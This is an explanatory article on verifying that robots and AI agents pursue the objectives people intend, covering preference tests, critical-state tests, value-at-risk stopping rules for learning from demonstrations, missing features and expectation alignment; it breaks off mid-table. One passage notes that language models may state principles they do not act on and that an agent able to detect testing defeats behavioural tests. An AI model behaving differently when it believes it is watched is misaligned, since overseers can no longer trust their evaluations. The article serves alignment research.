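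Actions reveal less than answers to preference questions when a robot finds two options equally good. A robot with a penalty of exactly 2 per patch is indifferent between A and B, so it may take B during the test and A the next day. A robot whose reward is zero everywhere may do the same. A preference question detects both robots if "equally good" is a possible answer. If the robot isn't rational, its action in one state also implies nothing about its actions in other states, so the assessor has to check every state. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) points out that this is often impossible for tasks such as driving, which have too many states.

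### Three shortcuts for agents that only show their actions

Many agents can't report weights or values, so Brown and colleagues also proposed three heuristics for choosing a few states in which to check the robot's actions.

The polytope heuristic prunes the inequalities as above, then checks what the robot does in the states that the remaining inequalities come from. For the delivery robot, that state is the depot, where it chooses between A and B.

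One heuristic for a short alignment test uses machine teaching, the study of which examples teach a learner the most. It finds a small set of trips that would convey the person's reward to an inverse reinforcement learner, then checks whether the robot takes the right action at each step of those trips.

The remaining heuristic uses critical states, an idea from Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. A state is critical if acting at random there is much worse than acting well:

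$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $t$ is a threshold. On an empty motorway, a slight change of speed hardly matters. When the car in front brakes hard, it matters a great deal.

This gap measures the stakes of a choice, but a high-stakes question may not help tell robots apart. If a junction offers a dry corridor with a cost of 6 and an open stairwell with a cost of 100, the gap is 47, and practically every robot will choose correctly. At a junction that offers only routes A and B, the gap is 1.5. A threshold of 5 would keep the stairwell question and drop the choice between A and B, which is the only question that catches the robot with a penalty of 0.5. The damage from such omissions is limited, because a wrong choice among $n$ actions loses at most $n$ times the gap, which is 3 here, but these losses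 can add up over a long task.

Huang and colleagues instead showed people the states that the robot itself treats as critical and left the judgement to them. In one study, 60 people saw two simulated driving policies that crashed about equally often, once per 700 steps and once per 640, although the second failed in some simple traffic situations. People who had seen ten critical states from each policy chose to take control from the worse one significantly more often. People who had seen a one-minute recording or randomly chosen states did not.

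In their other study, which used the video game Pong, the 72 participants trusted a policy much less after it took a wrong action in a critical state, but their trust did not fall significantly when a critical state was simply missing from the set. This weak response to missing states matters for misaligned objectives. A robot that gives too little weight to wet floors would leave out critical states in this way, since wet floors would rarely appear among them.

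### How well the tests worked

The island gridworld is a small map on which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into the surrounding water. The exact test for this map needs only two preference questions.

In Brown and colleagues' driving experiments, the person compared pairs of simulated drives and did not need to write down a reward. Each answer supplied an inequality. The method discarded answers that were probably mistakes and pairs that were nearly equal, then pruned the rest. The resulting tests classified up to 100% of the simulated robots correctly, and one had only six questions. In a pilot with labels from real people, accuracy was 72%.

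Accuracy depends on the mix of robots in the sample as well as on the test. If an experimenter draws the delivery robot's two weights at random in all directions, only 10% of robots satisfy both inequalities, so a test that failed every robot would be 90% accurate. As with Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's certificate, the mix also affects how likely a robot that passes is to be aligned. If a test correctly classifies 72% of aligned robots and 72% of misaligned ones, and 10% of the robots are aligned, only 22% of those that pass are aligned. If 90% of the robots are aligned, the figure is 96%, but most of that confidence comes from the mix of robots and not from the test.

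### One test for every building

Passing the question about A and B shows only that the robot chooses correctly in one building. The robot with a penalty of 3 per wet patch passes, yet takes the wrong route in the building with a 3-minute wet route and a 7-minute dry one, where the right choice requires $p > 4m$. The assessor could add a question about that building. Another question, about a building where the dry detour takes six minutes longer and the person would accept the wet patch, would add the condition $p < 6m$. Each new building narrows the range, but seems to need its own question.

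Brown and colleagues proved that if the assessor can construct environments freely, two are enough to verify alignment in an infinite set of others.

For example, suppose the person assigns a reward of 0 to each minute at the door, −5 to each minute on a wet floor and −100 to each minute in the loading bay. The assessor builds an environment where the robot starts on the wet floor and can either stay there for ever or enter a lottery. The lottery sends it to the door with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to the loading bay, in either case for ever. The person would be indifferent between staying and entering the lottery at $\alpha = 0.95$.

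The assessor sets $\alpha$ to 0.94 in one environment, so the person would stay, and to 0.96 in the other, so the person would take the lottery. A robot that makes both choices correctly must have a wet-floor penalty between 4 and 6 on the person's scale, unless it is indifferent among all three places. A robot with a penalty of 0.5 stays in both environments and fails the second, while a robot with a penalty of 10 takes the lottery in both and fails the first.

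The same two environments can offer such a choice in every other place at once, with the odds in each place matched to the person's reward there, so two environments are enough however large the building is. If the margin on the odds is $\varepsilon$, regret in any never-ending task over the same places is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ times the difference between the best and worst rewards. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, that limit is 200, as bad as two minutes in the loading bay. A tighter limit requires odds closer to the point of indifference.

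This result depends on strong conditions. The assessor must know the true reward of every place precisely enough to set the odds. The robot must understand the invented environment and treat its lotteries as real, which is reasonable for a planner in a simulator but much less so for a physical robot. The test also uses only two environments, but the robot must give an answer for each place in both, so a building with 10,000 places requires about 20,000 answers.

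Results for less convenient conditions are more discouraging. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) analyses a person and an AI agent who start with different beliefs and exchange messages until their estimates of an objective are close. For one task, Nayebi's procedure needs a number of messages that grows in proportion to the number of possible task states. An earlier result shows that if the two start with the same beliefs, the number of messages does not depend on the size of the task. A lower bound shows that no procedure can avoid the growth when there are exponentially many tasks or agents, and limited computing power and noisy messages make the problem much worse. The two-environment test seems to be short for a similar reason, because the person and the robot already share everything except the weights.

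### Agents that don't fit the assumptions

Four years after the original paper, Brown (2025) still presented "unit tests" for rewards as a research goal. Later work has mostly relaxed one or two of the assumptions at a time, and each relaxation has a drawback.

The assumption that the agent is rational fails for the robot from the first section whose camera misses wet patches. When asked, the robot ranks B above A, so it passes every test of its reward, but it still takes A in the building.

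*Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent without assuming that it is rational. The method needs a model of the environment, a policy that always does the same thing in the same state, and a written safety rule such as "never enter the lava". For each state, the algorithm computes the probability of obeying the rule if all untested decisions are as good as possible, and again if they are as bad as possible. It queries the policy where a decision makes the biggest difference, fixes those decisions in the model, and recomputes. A state counts as safe once its worst-case probability of obeying the rule is high enough.

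In a gridworld with 196 states, 33 queries were enough to classify every state, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. Testing in random order took queries in almost every state. On a simulated drone task with 25,517 states, the method found unsafe decisions in policies that their designers had built to be safe. For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group, which reduced the number of tests by a factor of up to five but can miss unsafe behaviour. The method's guarantee is stronger than that of a critical-state test because it also covers states that nobody queried. However, it applies only to the written rule, and a policy could satisfy that rule while pursuing an objective that nobody wants.

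Rationality also requires an agent's choices to be consistent. If an agent picks task X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, no reward function can explain its choices, and the inequalities are meaningless. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested twenty leading models from ten providers and found that such cycles become rarer as capability rises. This makes the rationality assumption more plausible for recent models, at least for the study's choices, which concerned questions to answer and occupational tasks.

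The assumption of shared linear features is harder to defend. Suppose a robot assigns a penalty of 5 to the first wet patch on a trip and nothing to later ones. It ranks B above A, as an aligned robot should. Given a 4-minute route with three wet patches and a 10-minute dry route, it takes the wet one, because its totals are 9 and 10. The person assigns 5 to every patch, so their totals are 19 and 10. The reproducibility study *[Re] Value Alignment Verification* tried the tests in gridworlds where the reward is not a weighted sum of the features, and where the agent has more actions. Features that the robot lacks entirely are a separate problem, which no set of questions about the existing features can solve.

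*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the weighted sum but replaces hand-made features with a language model's internal representation of a text. It uses the Bradley–Terry model to allow for noisy choices. The auditor compares a model's responses from before and after training and infers a probability distribution over the weights that could explain the difference. In the main experiment, the training had reduced toxic language, and the researchers knew which reward had been used.

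The distribution narrowed over five rounds of data, which Bou and colleagues treat as a sign that the ambiguity is shrinking. This is fairly weak evidence, because more data will narrow such a distribution almost regardless of whether the assumed form of the reward is right. Their retraining experiment is more convincing. Training a model on the reward inferred in the later rounds reduced its toxicity about as much as training it on the original reward. Training on the first round's reward led to broken, evasive text that merely avoided toxic words. The method gives no pass or fail result, so an assessor would still have to decide how much of the distribution must lie inside the aligned region.

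### Honest answers and people who know the right ones

A preference test relies on what the agent says it would do, but language models can easily say one thing and do another. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles that models state with their choices in concrete scenarios. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), the size of the gap depends on how researchers elicit the answers, including whether a model may reply "equal" or "it depends". An assessor could therefore reach different verdicts on the same model by changing which answers are allowed. *AI Revealed Preferences* avoids part of the problem by making models perform the tasks they choose, but that doesn't help if the agent can tell when it is being tested. For such agents, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proved in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that no finite set of behavioural tests can establish alignment.

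Even an honest agent's answers to one user's test may not hold for another user. *RobotValues* (2026) put household-robot planners in situations where human values conflict and found that the models struggled to follow explicit instructions to prioritise a value other than their default. A planner could therefore pass one person's test because its defaults happen to match that person's values, then fail to follow the next person's instructions.

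The person's answers are just as important because they set the standard for passing. One wrong answer reverses an inequality, so the test rejects every aligned robot. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the delivery robot's user would choose B over A about 95% of the time. If all six questions in a test were that easy, the user would answer all six correctly only 74% of the time.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that people conveyed their preferences to an AI better, on average, by making choices than by writing statements. Two well-selected choices could be enough to match a statement. People's beliefs about the agent may also be wrong, and *Goal Alignment* (2023) uses those beliefs to design better questions.

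The most informative questions are also the hardest for people to answer. To estimate the wet-patch penalty precisely, the assessor has to ask about routes with nearly equal costs. For the 3-minute wet route and the 7-minute dry one, whose costs differ by 1, the user answers correctly only 73% of the time under the model. Discarding such questions, as Brown and colleagues do in the driving experiments, protects good robots from failing by mistake, but it also lets through robots whose weights are somewhat wrong. That is acceptable if routes that are nearly equal in the test are also nearly equal in use. But if the robot passes twenty wet patches on a trip, a small error in the penalty has twenty times the effect on the trip's cost that it has with one patch.

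## Can a robot tell when it has been taught enough to be used?

An alignment test needs an assessor who already knows the right answers. A robot that learns from demonstrations can instead estimate its own regret and keep requesting demonstrations until the estimate is low enough. Trinh and colleagues worked out a rule for when it can stop, a condition they call demonstration sufficiency. The robot can't compute its regret directly because it doesn't know the true reward, but it can work out which rewards would explain the demonstrations and how badly its current policy would do under each.

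### Keeping several candidate rewards

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assigns a probability to each candidate reward instead of settling on one. It starts from a prior, $P(R)$, which describes what the robot assumes before any teaching, and updates it with every demonstrated choice of an action $a$ in a state $s$:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_{(s,a) \in D} \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,b)}}$$

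$D$ is the set of demonstrated choices, and $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the highest return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$ if $R$ is the reward. The number $\beta$ describes how reliable the teacher is. At 0 the teacher acts at random, and at high values it almost always picks the best action. The updated probabilities form the posterior.

Suppose the delivery robot knows that each minute carries a penalty of 1, and at first treats four penalties for a wet patch as equally likely: 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. It sets $\beta$ to 1. The person demonstrates route B. Under the model, a person would choose B 95% of the time if their wet-patch penalty were 5 and 18% of the time if it were 0.5. The higher penalties therefore become more probable, and each further demonstration of B raises their probability again.

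The robot plans with the most probable penalty, which is 5, and so takes B. For each candidate $R_i$ it then computes the normalised regret of its policy, using the gap between the best policy and one that acts at random:

$$X_i = \frac{\max_\pi V_{R_i}(\pi) - V_{R_i}(\pi_{\text{robot}})}{\max_\pi V_{R_i}(\pi) - V_{R_i}(\pi_{\text{rand}})}$$

| Candidate penalty | Normalised regret of taking B | Probability after 1 demonstration | After 2 | After 3 |
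|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 8.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 12.6% | 4.7% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0 | 34.2% | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| 5 | 0 | 44.6% | 58.6% | 67.5% |
| 95% value-at-risk | | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0 |

The value-at-risk $\nu_\alpha(X)$ is the lowest level that regret stays within with a probability of at least $\alpha$. The robot declares that it has had enough teaching when

$$\nu_\alpha(X) \le \varepsilon, \quad R \sim P(R \mid D)$$

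With $\alpha = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the delivery robot stops after the third demonstration. It still can't tell a penalty of 3 from a penalty of 5, but B is the best route under both.

The result holds only for the building in which the robot computed it. In the building with a 3-minute wet route and a 7-minute dry one, the same robot would take the dry route, which is the wrong choice for anyone whose penalty is below 4. The three candidate penalties in that range have a combined probability of about a third. With only two routes, always taking the worse one gives a normalised regret of 2, so the value-at-risk rises from 0 to 2 and the robot should ask for more teaching. A robot with a posterior can recompute the bound for every new building before it starts work, which a fixed test can't do.

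### Why the 95th of 100 samples is too low

Most robots have too many possible weights to list, so Trinh and colleagues sample from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that spends more time at more probable rewards. They then compute $X$ for each sample.

With 100 samples in ascending order, the 95th looks like the natural estimate of the 95% value-at-risk. But the number of samples that happen to fall below the true value varies by chance. The probability that the $j$-th smallest of $n$ samples lies above the true value-at-risk is

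$$\sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \binom{n}{i} \alpha^i (1-\alpha)^{n-i}$$

| Sample used (of 100) | Chance that it is above the true 95% value-at-risk |
|---|---|
| 95th | 38% |
| 98th | 88% |
| 99th | 96% |
| 100th | 99.4% |

With 100 samples ranked from lowest to highest risk, a robot that used the 95th would underestimate its 95th-percentile risk more often than not. To be 95% confident of an upper bound, it has to use the 99th. With 1,000 samples it can use the 962nd, which is much closer to the 95% point, and with fewer than 59 samples even the largest is not a safe bound. The formula is valid only for independent samples, but neighbouring steps of a random walk resemble each other, so the robot needs more samples than this calculation gives.

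The two 95% figures in this procedure mean different things. One limits the doubt about what the teacher wants, which only further teaching can reduce. The other limits the error from drawing a finite number of samples, which more computing time can reduce.

### A threshold of 0.3 of what?

Trinh and colleagues use a random policy as the reference for normalising regret, and that choice can decide whether a robot passes. For a delivery robot that takes route A, normalised regret is 0.64 on their scale but 0.27 as a share of the range from the best route to the worst. With a threshold of 0.3, the robot would fail on their scale and pass on the other.

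Normalising by the random policy also makes a robot look better in a more dangerous building. If the building gains route D, which crosses the loading bay and costs the person 105, a random choice costs 34.25 on average. The robot still takes A and still has a regret of 3, but its normalised regret falls from 0.64 to 0.11, so it now passes because the building got worse. An assessor who wants the threshold to mean the same thing in every building should use a fixed denominator, or state regret in units that people understand, such as minutes of delay.

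### How well does the rule work?

The bound comes from Brown and Niekum's *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They gave a simulated car one demonstration of safe driving and used the bound to rank three policies. The first avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, the second changed lanes at random without regard to other cars, and the third tried to hit other cars. Their upper bounds on regret were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, which ranked them correctly. A worst-case bound, which allows any reward however implausible, put the safe policy last because its choice of lanes differed most from the demonstration.

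Ignoring implausible rewards also greatly reduces the number of demonstrations needed. Trinh and colleagues calculated that two older bounds would need 1,624,056 and 3,654,126 demonstrations to guarantee a normalised regret of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence in their gridworlds. Even at a threshold of 0.5, the smaller figure was 64,963. Their own method gave a bound close to 0 in a simple 5-by-5 grid after five or six demonstrations. The comparison is a little unfair to the older bounds, which don't rely on a prior or a model of the teacher's mistakes, but they require too many demonstrations to be practical for teaching a robot.

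To test the stopping rule, Trinh and colleagues checked whether each robot's true regret was within the threshold when it declared itself ready. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 when a robot makes no false declarations and misses no opportunities to stop. In the discrete domains (a gridworld and a driving task), F1 was close to 1 for every threshold from 0.1 to 0.5. A rule that stops when the policy no longer changes had significantly lower scores. A rule that checks the policy against held-out demonstrations did not score significantly differently, but it needed many more demonstrations.

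F1 is a weak summary for a safety decision because it penalises both kinds of error equally. A robot that keeps asking for demonstrations after it has learned enough wastes the teacher's time, while one that stops too early may go to work with the wrong objective. The experiments with noisy teachers report false declarations of readiness separately. Overall accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, but the rate of false declarations stayed below 5% only until about 20% were suboptimal.

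The accuracy of the bounds depends on $\beta$, which sets how reliable the learner assumes the teacher to be. Brown and Niekum had a teacher take a random action 20% of the time. The bounds were accurate when the learner assumed moderate reliability. When it assumed near-perfect reliability, it treated the teacher's random actions as deliberate, and the bounds were often below the true regret. Trinh and colleagues suggest estimating each teacher's reliability before the teaching starts.

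In one study, 11 people taught a simulated agent until it declared itself ready, then rated its policy from 1 to 5.

| Gridworld results | Value-at-risk rule | Policy stops changing | Held-out demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Average rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |

The saving in demonstrations was statistically significant, but the difference in ratings was not. In the driving task the shares were 25%, 69% and 60%. The participants needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated teachers, perhaps because people choose informative examples while the simulated teachers picked states at random. About 14% of the participants' gridworld demonstrations and 8% of their driving demonstrations were suboptimal, so real teachers were within the range that the rule tolerates, though not by a wide margin. The study is good evidence that the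 rule saves effort but weaker evidence about safety, since the ratings depended on people noticing faults in a display of the policy.

### Comparing with a policy people already trust

Sometimes a robot comes with a default policy that is safe but not very good. The natural question is then whether the learned policy is an improvement. If $V_{\text{new}}$ is the return of the learned policy and $V_{\text{old}}$ that of the default policy, Trinh and colleagues define the percentage improvement as

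$$\frac{V_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{old}}}{V_{\text{old}}}$$

and compute it for each sampled reward. Because the robot now needs a lower bound, it uses a value near the bottom of the sorted list, and it stops when that value exceeds the required improvement. In the discrete domains F1 fell from 1.00 at a required improvement of 20% to 0.95 at 60%, mostly because robots underestimated themselves and kept asking, which is the less harmful mistake.

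The formula gives the wrong sign when the default's return is negative, as it is whenever the reward consists only of penalties. Suppose the delivery robot's default is route C, with a return of −17, and it learns to take route B, with a return of −6. The formula gives −65%, even though the robot has improved a lot. Dividing by 17 instead of −17 corrects the sign. The percentage also changes if a constant is added to every return. A bonus of 20 for each completed delivery doesn't change which route is best, but the returns become 3 and 14 and the improvement becomes 367%. Requiring only that the difference in returns is above zero avoids both problems, and may be more useful when the baseline is known to be safe.

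### Asking for the right demonstration

A robot that can estimate where its regret might be high can ask for help there. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposed choosing queries that reduce the value-at-risk of the learned policy. Trinh and colleagues tried this in their discrete domains by requesting a demonstration from the state with the highest value-at-risk. They needed about 13% fewer states, with no loss of accuracy.

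High regret from a starting point may be due to a choice much later in the trip, so the robot can end up asking in the wrong place. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead request the demonstration that should reveal most about whether the current policy is right in each state. They also give the first guarantee of this kind for teachers who make mistakes. If $\delta$ is the acceptable probability that regret exceeds $\varepsilon$, the expected number of demonstrations is at most

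$$\frac{4\,h\,|A|^2(|A|-1)^3|S|}{\delta\left(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)^2}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $h$ is a limit on the robot's initial uncertainty about which choices are right. For 100 states, 4 actions, $\beta = 4$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, this is about 1.5 trillion. In their experiments on random 10-by-10 grids, a version of the method met the 0.1 standard after about 50 demonstrated choices. The theorem is therefore useful as proof that the teaching will end, and useless for scheduling it. It also assumes that the robot knows $\beta$ and that the world has a finite number of states.

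### Checking the robot's reasons

More demonstrations don't help if they all come from the same kind of situation. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a self-driving car whose training data always shows dogs accompanied by people. The designers want the car to stop for people or dogs, but the data also fits stopping only for people, only for people with dogs, or for every object on the road. In the paper's tests, ranking more trajectories stopped improving the learned reward after 128 trajectories when the reward was a weighted sum and after 1,024 when it was a neural network.

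In their method, the car explains its reward in a situation that appears in the data, such as a person walking two dogs. The explanation shows how much each feature contributes. If "dogs" contributes almost nothing, the tester can predict that the car will not stop for a stray dog, even though it has never been shown one. The tester rejects the explanation, the car presents one from another plausible reward, and the tester picks the better of the two. Each choice rules out some of the plausible rewards.

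If the reward is a weighted sum, a single exact explanation from the tester would reveal every weight. Each choice between two random explanations halves the remaining volume of candidate rewards on average, so 7 choices would remove 99% of the original volume. In practice the explanations are not random, and the experiments used 64 choices for weighted-sum rewards and 256 for neural networks.

The type of explanation made a large difference. In a version of the dog problem where the best possible average reward was −2.00, learning from ranked trajectories alone gave −4.19. Adding gradient-based explanations, which show the direction and strength of each feature's effect, raised it to −2.01. Adding saliency maps instead, which show only strength, lowered it to −15.6, because the car learned that dogs matter but not whether to stop for them.

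This check complements the value-at-risk rule, under which a robot can qualify as ready in a building without dogs or lava, with no measure of how it would behave around either. The check also requires more skill from the person. The propositions assume that the tester always judges correctly, and the five test domains were simulations with no human testers reported. *Tell me why* (2024) points out that the method works only where people can understand the features, which is a serious restriction for a reward computed from camera images.

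### When the true reward is not among the candidates

Every bound so far assumes that the robot's candidates include something close to the true reward. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong, though common. If a feature is missing, the robot can be confident and wrong.

Suppose the delivery robot can't detect wet floors but does record narrow corridors, and that routes A and C happen to be both narrow and wet. It considers penalties of 0.5, 1, 3 and 5 for a narrow corridor, and the person demonstrates B three times. The probabilities are then exactly the same as before, so the value-at-risk falls to 0 and the robot reports that it is ready. In the building with the 3-minute wet route and the 7-minute dry one, both corridors are wide, so the 3-minute route is best under every candidate penalty. The robot therefore computes a bound of 0 there, but its true normalised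 regret is 2.

In their work on representations, Bobu and colleagues argue that mismatches like this are the normal case, because designers can't list in advance everything that people might care about. They propose measuring the agreement between the robot's features $\phi_R$ and the person's features $\phi_H$ as

$$\psi(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_s \left\lVert F^\top \phi_R(s) - \phi_H(s) \right\rVert^2 - \lambda \dim(\Phi_R)$$

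The first term measures how closely a linear transformation, $F$, can recover the person's features from the robot's. The second penalises a long list of features, since irrelevant ones make false correlations more likely. For example, width and time can stand in for wetness only as long as the wet corridors are the narrow ones. The formula defines the goal well but is hard to use as a test, because $\phi_H$ is in the person's head.

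A robot can sometimes detect from the demonstrations that none of its candidate rewards is right. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) infer $\beta$, which measures how closely the person's actions fit a reward, together with the reward weights. If the person seems to act almost at random under every candidate, all the candidates are probably wrong, and the robot can stop and ask.

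Suppose a delivery robot records only how many minutes each route takes, and a person keeps choosing the 6-minute route over the 4-minute one. The best-fitting value of $\beta$ is 0.14. With that value, the model expects the person to choose the 6-minute route 36% of the time, barely more than the 33% expected from a random choice among three routes. A robot that also records wet patches can explain the same choices perfectly. The low $\beta$ is a sign that the first robot's model is missing something, but it doesn't show what.

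Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues tested the idea with 12 people who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup across a table. The robot had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. When people steered around the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right objective. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, its confidence was low under every hypothesis.

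The method failed when the researchers changed the starting position. From the new position, some demonstrations that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. In the delivery example, the robot would make the same mistake about corridor width, and the fitted $\beta$ would be high. Richer sets of features make this mistake more likely, because some combination of them will explain almost any demonstration.

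In a separate study, 12 people corrected the arm by pushing it while it was moving. On tasks where the robot could not explain the corrections, discounting them led to significantly lower regret than learning from every push. The two methods did equally well when the corrections were explainable. Discounting a correction prevents the robot from learning something false, but it doesn't teach the robot what the person wanted.

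A demonstration in a place where the two features don't always occur together would expose the delivery robot's mistake. If the person took the 7-minute dry route in the second building, a robot that saw only two wide corridors would have given that choice a probability of 1.8%. But the robot will not ask for this demonstration, because its value-at-risk there is 0, so someone who suspects the confusion has to provide it.

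### Newer work on neglected features

A robot can also learn the wrong weight for a feature that it does record. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who demonstrates how to carry coffee across a table and concentrates on keeping the cup upright. The cup passes a laptop at varying distances. Most learning methods treat this variation as evidence that the person doesn't care about the laptop, but the person may have been too busy with the cup to attend to it. A robot that uses a single $\beta$ for the whole demonstration could become very confident in the wrong weight for the laptop.

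Their method gives each feature its own reliability, $\beta_i$. If $\beta_i$ is close to 0, the demonstrations fit any weight on that feature equally well. The robot measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations and compares this with the variation in simulated policies that pursue the feature or ignore it. It then names the features that look neglected and asks for demonstrations that take them into account.

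In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations that followed a request from the robot naming a feature raised the learned reward's normalised score by 0.021 on average. Demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and demonstrations after watching the robot's current behaviour lowered it by 0.016. The effects are small but statistically clear. The robot's request always named the correct feature, so the study tested whether people can use a good request, not whether the robot can find one. The researchers tested detection only with simulated teachers.

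Two papers from October 2026 continue in this direction. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) assumes the robot can already detect neglected features and studies how it should resolve them with preference questions. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether the reward needs each available feature, based on the instruction, past corrections and the person's answer to a clarifying question.

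Language models could make the missing-feature problem less common. Merker and colleagues note that these models can extract relevant features from a description of the task, and a language model would probably list wet floors for a delivery robot without prompting. But Merker and colleagues assume that the feature is already on a candidate list, and *Asking Smarter Questions* does too. A user may want the robot to avoid one corridor because a patient sleeps there in the afternoon, and no general description of the task would mention that.

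## What if people's expectations rest on a wrong picture of the agent or its surroundings?

A person can give a robot the right reward for the building they have in mind and still be surprised by what it does. Suppose the delivery robot's user writes down a penalty of 1 per minute and 5 per wet patch, but leaves out the 100-minute penalty for the loading bay because they believe the robot can't open the bay door. The door now opens automatically, so route D, the 5-minute dry route through the bay, has a total penalty of 5 under the written reward, compared with 6 for route B. The robot takes D, and its regret is 99.

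The person is wrong about what the robot can do. The two weights are right, the sensors work and the planning is sound.

### Expectation alignment

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, assume that people start with expectations about what the agent will do, then look for a reward function that should produce that behavior, given their own beliefs about the agent and the task.

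The person's picture, $D^H$, and the robot's, $D^R$, each contain the states, the available actions and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. An expectation limits how often the robot visits a set of states $S_e$:

$$\sum_{s \in S_e} x^\pi(s) \;\, \mathcal{O} \;\, k$$

Here $x^\pi(s)$ is the occupancy frequency, which measures how often policy $\pi$ visits state $s$, with later visits counting for less. $\mathcal{O}$ is a relation such as $=$ or $>$, and $k$ is a number between 0 and 1. "Stay out of the loading bay" becomes $x^\pi(\text{bay}) = 0$, and "reach the door" becomes $x^\pi(\text{door}) > 0$.

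A reward is human-sufficient if every policy that the person thinks could result from it meets all their expectations in their own picture. A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if some policy that is optimal for the robot breaks at least one expectation in the real building. The user's reward is both human-sufficient and misspecified. Unlike the reward distances and regret bounds in earlier sections, this definition does not require a true reward function. However, it does not measure how serious a broken expectation is, so a trip among forklifts counts the same as a trip through a forbidden but harmless storeroom.

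People could in principle state their expectations directly. Mechergui and Sreedharan give two reasons why they usually don't: the list may be much longer than a reward function, and people leave out whatever they think is impossible, such as the robot jumping onto a table.

They also prove that sometimes no reward both looks right to the person and works for the robot. Their example has two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who has the switches mixed up will accept only rewards that make the unsafe switch the best choice.

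The proof depends on each reward being tied to a state and an action. The agent can't act in the end states, so the supervisor can reward only the pressing of a switch. If the supervisor could reward arrival in the safe state, the same reward would work in both pictures, because the robot knows which switch leads there. Rewards for outcomes therefore work better than rewards for actions when the person's picture is wrong, but they still fail when the person leaves something out, as with the loading bay.

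### Working back from the reward to the expectations

Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm assumes that the person wants the robot to reach some states and never enter others. The algorithm isn't told which states these are, but the stated reward narrows them down. If the person chose the reward sensibly, every policy that is optimal in their picture reaches all the goal states and avoids all the forbidden ones. So any state that all of these policies visit may be a goal, and any state that they all avoid may be forbidden.

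Each check is a linear program over occupancy frequencies. To test whether a state is possibly forbidden, the program searches for a policy that enters the state and still has the best possible return in the person's picture. To test whether a state is possibly a goal, it searches for a policy that has the same return but avoids the state.

A final program uses the robot's own picture and looks for a policy that satisfies all the possible expectations at once:

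$$\min_{x,\,d} \sum_i d_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x(s_i) = d_i \;\text{ or }\; x(s_i) + d_i \ge \eta, \quad d_i \ge 0$$

The first condition applies to states that may be forbidden and the second to states that may be goals. The values of $x$ are limited to frequencies that the robot can produce. Each $d_i$ measures how far the policy falls short on one state, and $\eta$ is a small positive number. The paper prints 0 in place of $\eta$, but every policy would satisfy the condition with 0, so the intended number must be positive. If every $d_i$ is zero, the robot uses the policy without asking. Otherwise, for each state with a positive $d_i$, it asks "do I need to avoid this?" or "do I need to visit this?" It treats confirmed expectations as binding, drops the others and solves the program again. If no policy satisfies the confirmed expectations, it reports that there is no solution.

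In the delivery user's picture, only route B is optimal. The lobby and the door on that route are possible goals, while the corridors on A and C and the loading bay are possibly forbidden. In the real building, route B still reaches both possible goals and avoids every possibly forbidden place, so the robot takes it and has no regret, although nobody told it about the forklifts.

Suppose the lobby closes for repairs and the user doesn't know. Every remaining route misses a possible goal and enters a possibly forbidden place. If the program tries D first, the robot asks whether it must visit the lobby (no) and whether it must avoid the bay (yes). That leaves A and C. If each corridor counts as one state, the program ranks them equally, because it minimises broken expectations and ignores the stated reward. The robot may ask about the corridor on C, learn that the user doesn't forbid it, and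 take C at a cost of 17 instead of A at a cost of 9. A developer could correct this by choosing, among the policies that meet the expectations, the one that scores best on the stated reward.

The algorithm is also very cautious. If someone installs a lift that makes the trip dry and only 2 minutes long, and the user hasn't heard about it, the algorithm treats the lift as possibly forbidden. The robot then keeps taking B and never asks, since B satisfies every possible expectation.

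### How well it works

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five kinds of grid world, with four sizes of each and five random layouts per size. The simulated person's picture was wrong in some respect, such as which doors a robot could use or where the obstacles were. The largest grids gave these averages:

| Task | Grid | Questions asked | Seconds | Expectations broken by the comparison method |
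|---|---|---|---|---|
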